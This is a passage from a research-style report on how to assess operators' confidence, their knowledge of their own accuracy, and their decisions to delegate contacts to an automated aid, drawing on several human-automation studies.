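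With both the human's and the automation's answers, the assessor can work out what the human would have scored under other rules, such as handing the automation every contact on which her confidence was below 70%. If the assessor tries many rules, the best one will look better than it is, because it partly fits chance results in that session. It is safer to choose the rule using half of the contacts and score it on the other half.

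The last step can also show how much better the decisions could have been. In the apartment study in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, always using the AI would have cut the average error of estate agents who had seen explanations by about €70,000. Knowing exactly which apartments they could price better than the AI would have cut it by only about €21,000 more.

### When to ask for confidence

The best time to collect confidence ratings and delegation decisions depends on the job. In the loan study in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, finance workers rated their confidence and decided what to delegate for all 30 loans before predicting any of them. This resembles a job in which people delegate work to avoid doing it. But in the change-detection experiment by McAnally and colleagues, confidence ratings made before answering predicted accuracy much less well than ratings made afterwards. An operator who classifies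 every contact first will probably know more about her errors than one who hands contacts over after a glance. To predict how an operator will perform on a real watch, an assessor should follow the order she uses there, then ask her to classify the contacts she handed over.

A person's confidence before advice can't substitute for their confidence afterwards, because the first describes their own judgement and the second describes the joint answer. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, average accuracy rose from 55% before people saw the AI's answer to 73% afterwards. Someone with average accuracy who reported 70% confidence both times would have been 15 points overconfident at first and 3 points underconfident at the end.

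If the aid's answer normally appears with the contact, asking people to answer first changes how they use the aid. The assessor could instead hide the aid on a random share of the contacts. The person's answers on those contacts would measure her knowledge, and her answers on the rest would show how she normally works with the aid. However, the assessor could estimate the person's losses only from averages, because she would have given no independent answer on the contacts where the aid was shown.

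Randomly mixing the two kinds of contact would also make practice and tiredness affect both equally. Jussupow's experiment with medical students and doctors has one round without AI followed by two with it, so practice and tiredness could affect the comparison.

### Does asking change the answer?

Asking people how confident they are can change how well they perform, an effect psychologists call reactivity. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* describes senior managers who took a 36-item abstract reasoning test. Those who rated their confidence after each item did significantly worse than those who gave no ratings, after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. In other studies the paper reviews, ratings tended to worsen the performance of people who had little self-confidence to begin with and improve it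 for those who had a lot. If an organisation used confidence ratings to select operators, the ratings could widen the performance gap between confident and unconfident candidates.

Confidence ratings may change performance because of their wording. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, compared people who rated their confidence with people who made an irrelevant rating. Some of the irrelevant ratings contained the word "confident", and the results suggest that this word alone was enough to change performance. Rewording the confidence rating to avoid "confident" removed the effect. An assessor could therefore ask "How likely is it that your answer is right?", which also gives the probability needed to measure calibration.

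The problem seems smaller in simple perceptual tasks. According to *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, ratings after a decision have usually slowed people down in such tasks but had little or no effect on accuracy, and in the paper's own experiments they affected neither speed nor accuracy. Most research on reactivity to confidence ratings concerns complex reasoning, according to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. A surveillance task probably falls between spotting a shape and solving a reasoning puzzle.

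These results cover accuracy and speed but not delegation. An operator who has just typed "55%" may be more likely to hand the contact over to the automation than one who only feels vaguely unsure. To find out, an assessor could have some operators assess the same contacts without rating their confidence. If those who gave ratings handed over more of the contacts they got wrong, the rating procedure would be making everyday control look better than it is.

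What operators are told about the aid may also affect how accurate they think they are. In a conference abstract from the US Naval Submarine Medical Research Laboratory, Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) report that people thought they were more accurate when the technology had the role of a "tool" than a "teammate". The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so they may in fact have been more accurate. Assessors should still describe the aid to everyone in the same words.

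### Rewards and the cases people hand over

Asking people to make their own predictions for cases they delegate can distort the results if those predictions aren't rewarded. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, the researchers told participants in advance that they would have to make predictions for delegated cases as well, so nobody could save time by delegating. But those predictions didn't count towards the bonus. People who put less effort into them would have made more errors on the cases they had delegated, and so would have seemed better at choosing what to delegate than they were.

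One remedy is to count the operator's own answer on a random tenth of all contacts, whether or not she delegated them. She would then have a reason to try on every contact. The rule would reduce what she gains or loses by delegating but not reverse it, so her best choice for each contact would stay the same.

If answering everything takes too long, she could answer a random sample of the contacts she hands over, though the results would be less precise. If she hands over 40 contacts and would get just under half of them right, an estimate of her accuracy from 20 of them would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, compared with 8 if she answered all 40.

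Rewards can also encourage honest confidence. Suppose the operator really believes that she has a probability *q* of being right, but reports *f*. If she loses money in proportion to her Brier score, her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

which is smallest when *f* equals *q*. With a true belief of 70%, she expects to lose 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she reports certainty. This works only if she cares about the expected payment and the report has no other consequences, unlike in the image experiments, where people seem to have inflated their ratings to keep images for themselves. The assessor should therefore keep the ratings separate from the rule that decides who handles a case, and avoid using them to rank staff. Rewards also can't correct sincere mistakes, which may be why a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent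 overestimates in the second LSAT study.

### Few errors, rare threats and disputed answers

An operator who is right 97% of the time would need to classify about 1,000 contacts to make 30 errors. The assessor can shorten the test by including more hard contacts, but the results then reflect a harder watch than the real one. If the assessor also records how common each kind of contact is in practice, they can weight the results to correct for this. The assessor can instead pool many operators' results, which can show whether the aid's design works but not which operators need training.

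Rare threats create a similar problem, and adding more of them to the test can badly distort calibration. Suppose an operator recognises 80% of threats and correctly passes 90% of harmless contacts. In a test with 100 contacts, half of them threats, she would give 45 warnings, of which 40 (89%) would be correct. If only one contact in 100 were a threat, she would give 107 warnings per 1,000 contacts, of which 8 (about 7%) would be correct. An operator who always felt 89% sure of her warnings would be well calibrated in the test but far too confident on a real watch where threats are that rare.

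Smith and colleagues list target prevalence among the influences on performance with automation, so her skill and habits may change as well. The assessor should tell her how common threats are, as the researchers in the loan study did with defaults, and run at least some sessions with threats at a realistic rate. Those sessions would contain too few threats to measure her resolution on threats, but they could show whether she adjusts her confidence and her use of the aid.

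Some tasks have no agreed right answer. An answer agreed by experts, as in the mock air defence study, is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. An assessor could have several experts judge each case independently, then score only the cases on which nearly all of them agree, although this would remove many of the hardest cases. For a plan or a report, the assessor could plant known mistakes in the aid's output and ask the person how likely it is that something important is wrong.

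An assessor can measure control sensitivity even when nobody knows the right answers, by checking whether people hand over or double-check the work they feel least sure about. But without the right answers, the assessor can't tell whether people's doubts are justified or whether acting on them improves the result.

### Questionnaires or behaviour?

Questionnaires are much quicker than this procedure. Varghese and Sharma (2026), in *Measuring human metacognition in GPT-assisted cognition*, adapted an established one, the Metacognitive Awareness Inventory, for people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their version has 59 true-or-false statements about planning, monitoring and evaluating work with a chatbot. They tested the statements on 136 people, then on another 959. Most participants were Indian students, and all were between 18 and 25.

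Analysis of the first sample left 23 statements in three groups. These groups fitted the second sample poorly because two of them overlapped. Varghese and Sharma merged those two and dropped one more statement, which left nine statements about getting tasks done with the chatbot and 13 about regulating and reflecting on its use. The revised version fitted acceptably, but they seem to have revised and tested it on the same 959 people, so it still needs to be confirmed in another sample.

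The questionnaire's overall reliability was 0.81, meaning people answered its 22 statements fairly consistently. However, its two factors explained on average only 22% and 17% of the variance in their statements, well below the usual standard of 50%. The factors also correlated at 0.80, so the questionnaire can't separate them very clearly. Neither factor corresponds to knowledge or control as measured here. The second, for instance, combines statements about knowing which information matters with statements about changing strategy.

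One statement is also questionable because it describes sometimes feeling confident in the chatbot's information and not verifying it. People who agree with it also tend to agree with the other statements about getting tasks done, so uncritical use seems to raise the score. In addition, 410 of the 959 people said they rarely used such chatbots, so they had had little chance to form the habits they were describing.

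Varghese and Sharma did not compare the scores with performance on any task, and they recommend adding behavioural data in future. Until someone makes that comparison, a high score shows only that people say they monitor their work with a chatbot. It does not show whether they notice the chatbot's mistakes or their own.

A US Army study did compare questionnaires with behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did four simulated flight tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any task, and the system also suggested it when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that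 was 90% reliable.

Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they answered 12 about their trust in this system. Aviators who generally trusted automation more also reported more trust in this system (*p* = 0.047). But neither questionnaire significantly predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed a prompt.

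The situation predicted behaviour better. Aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They followed more prompts when their workload was high. The automation's reliability made no significant difference, perhaps because five minutes was too short for them to notice it.

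Ranes and colleagues reasonably conclude that questionnaires alone can't predict whether aviators will use automation, but their study doesn't show that trust is irrelevant. With 17 people, a correlation between general trust and average use would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The questionnaires also asked about automation as a whole, while use depended heavily on the task. Nobody asked the aviators how well they expected to do without automation. If people compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves, trust alone should predict their behaviour poorly.

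A trust questionnaire may also help predict how much people use an aid without showing whether they use it on the right cases, as in the apartment study.

Behaviour alone doesn't show why someone relies on automation. In a table of recommended measures, Ranes and colleagues define reliance as making no attempt to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes. An aviator could leave it running because she trusts it, doubts herself, is too busy to look or hasn't noticed the mistake. To explain her behaviour, an assessor needs some self-reports, including her confidence in each decision. Self-reports are most useful when they concern a specific case that the assessor can score, or something that only the person can know, such as how much she wants to make the decision herself.

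### How other assessments compare

The loan study comes closest to the procedure. Other studies collect some of the same data for different purposes.

| Study | Own answer on every case | Confidence | Belief about the aid | Choice to keep or hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing (Not) to Know*, loans | Yes | For each loan, before answering | For each loan | Yes |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, alarm system | Only in the block without the system | One rating per block | One trust rating per block | No, the cue always appeared |
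| Adams-White and colleagues, mock air defence | Yes | For each decision | No aid | No aid |
| Ranes and colleagues, aviation | No | No | General trust questionnaires | Yes |

Even the loan study doesn't fully separate knowledge from control. The researchers treat delegation as the control decision and judge its effectiveness by the joint results, but poor knowledge lowers those results even when people's choices follow their confidence perfectly. Their data could be used to calculate control sensitivity separately. However, each participant saw the details of only 25 loans before deciding whether to delegate, which is too few to assess individuals. Participants also could not choose to check a loan.

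Others assume a link between knowledge and control without testing it. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews* predicts that operators who misjudge their own performance will regulate their actions poorly, but the correlation it reports is between self-assessment and trust. *SCAN* describes one form of over-reliance as a failure of both monitoring and control. In this form, people correctly class a task as one where the AI should only assist them, but supervise the AI as if it could replace them. Since they class the task correctly, poor control seems the more likely problem. Measuring their confidence in the AI's answers would help show whether they also fail to notice its mistakes.

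Defence organisations use much broader frameworks. The Institute for Defense Analyses prepared one for the US Defense Department's testing office. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures into capabilities (what the team can do), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (the results), with separate lists for the team, the human and the machine. The lists include situational awareness, trust, workload, reliance, timeliness and how close decisions come to the best possible.

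Many of these fall outside the procedure, which treats each contact as a separate decision. In one of their examples, a drone looks for disaster survivors, a robot carries them out and a medic treats them. Assessing only the medic's decisions would miss a failure that began when the drone sent the wrong location. The framework also covers fatigue and workload, which could explain why an operator's control gets worse during a watch.

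However, the list of human measures includes trust in the machine and reliance on it, but not how well people know their own accuracy. Without a measure of people's confidence in their own answers, an evaluator can't tell whether they relied on the machine in the right cases. Wojton and colleagues argue that mission results alone can't reveal a team's weaknesses. They think existing measures work well for people who use machines as tools, and an aid that only classifies contacts would count as a tool. Yet poor knowledge and poor control can lead to almost the same score with such an aid, so results alone can't reveal the weaknesses of people using tools either.

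They also recommend that evaluators who assess a human ability assess its counterpart in the machine. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) proposes this for metacognition. It distinguishes between how well an AI's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones and how well the AI adjusts its decisions to uncertainty and risk. This distinction matters when the aid can also pass cases to the person. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze and colleagues) describes a threshold above which the aid decides for itself and below which it has less autonomy. An aid with informative confidence ratings but a badly chosen threshold would have good metacognitive knowledge and poor metacognitive control, and adjusting the threshold would be easier than retraining the aid.

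### Four profiles

The remedy depends on the combination of knowledge and control. The table below compares four operators who are each right on 70 of 100 contacts alone and sure about 60. Each hands over 40 contacts to an aid that is right on 75% of contacts of every kind. Operators with good knowledge are right on 51 of the 60 contacts they are sure about, and those with poor knowledge are right on 43. Operators with good control hand over the 40 contacts they are unsure about, while those with poor control hand over 20 they are sure about and 20 they are unsure about.

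Three of the four score between 72 and 73.5, less than the aid scores alone, so their scores barely distinguish them. When knowledge is poor, better control adds less than one point, because the operator is acting on doubts that are nearly worthless. Real operators would also fall between these extremes, and with only 100 contacts, chance could easily put someone in the wrong row. The table also leaves out the operator who follows her doubts but hands over too few contacts, and who needs a different threshold rather than practice at following her doubts.

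| Knowledge | Control | Gamma, confidence and being right | Gamma, doubt and handing over | Joint score | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.72 | 1.00 | 81 | Leave her choices alone. To improve further, train her at the task, improve the aid or show her how sure it is of each answer. |
| Good | Poor | 0.72 | 0.33 | 73.5 | Find out what she believes about the aid, how much effort handing over takes and how much she wants to decide herself. If these don't explain her choices, have her practise a simple rule for handing over. |
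| Poor | Good | 0.10 | 1.00 | 73 | Give her feedback on individual answers and teach her to recognise the contacts she gets wrong. Until her doubts improve, let the aid decide everything, which would score 75. |
| Poor | Poor | 0.10 | 0.33 | 72 | Let the aid decide everything for now. Work on her knowledge first, then test whether she acts on it. |
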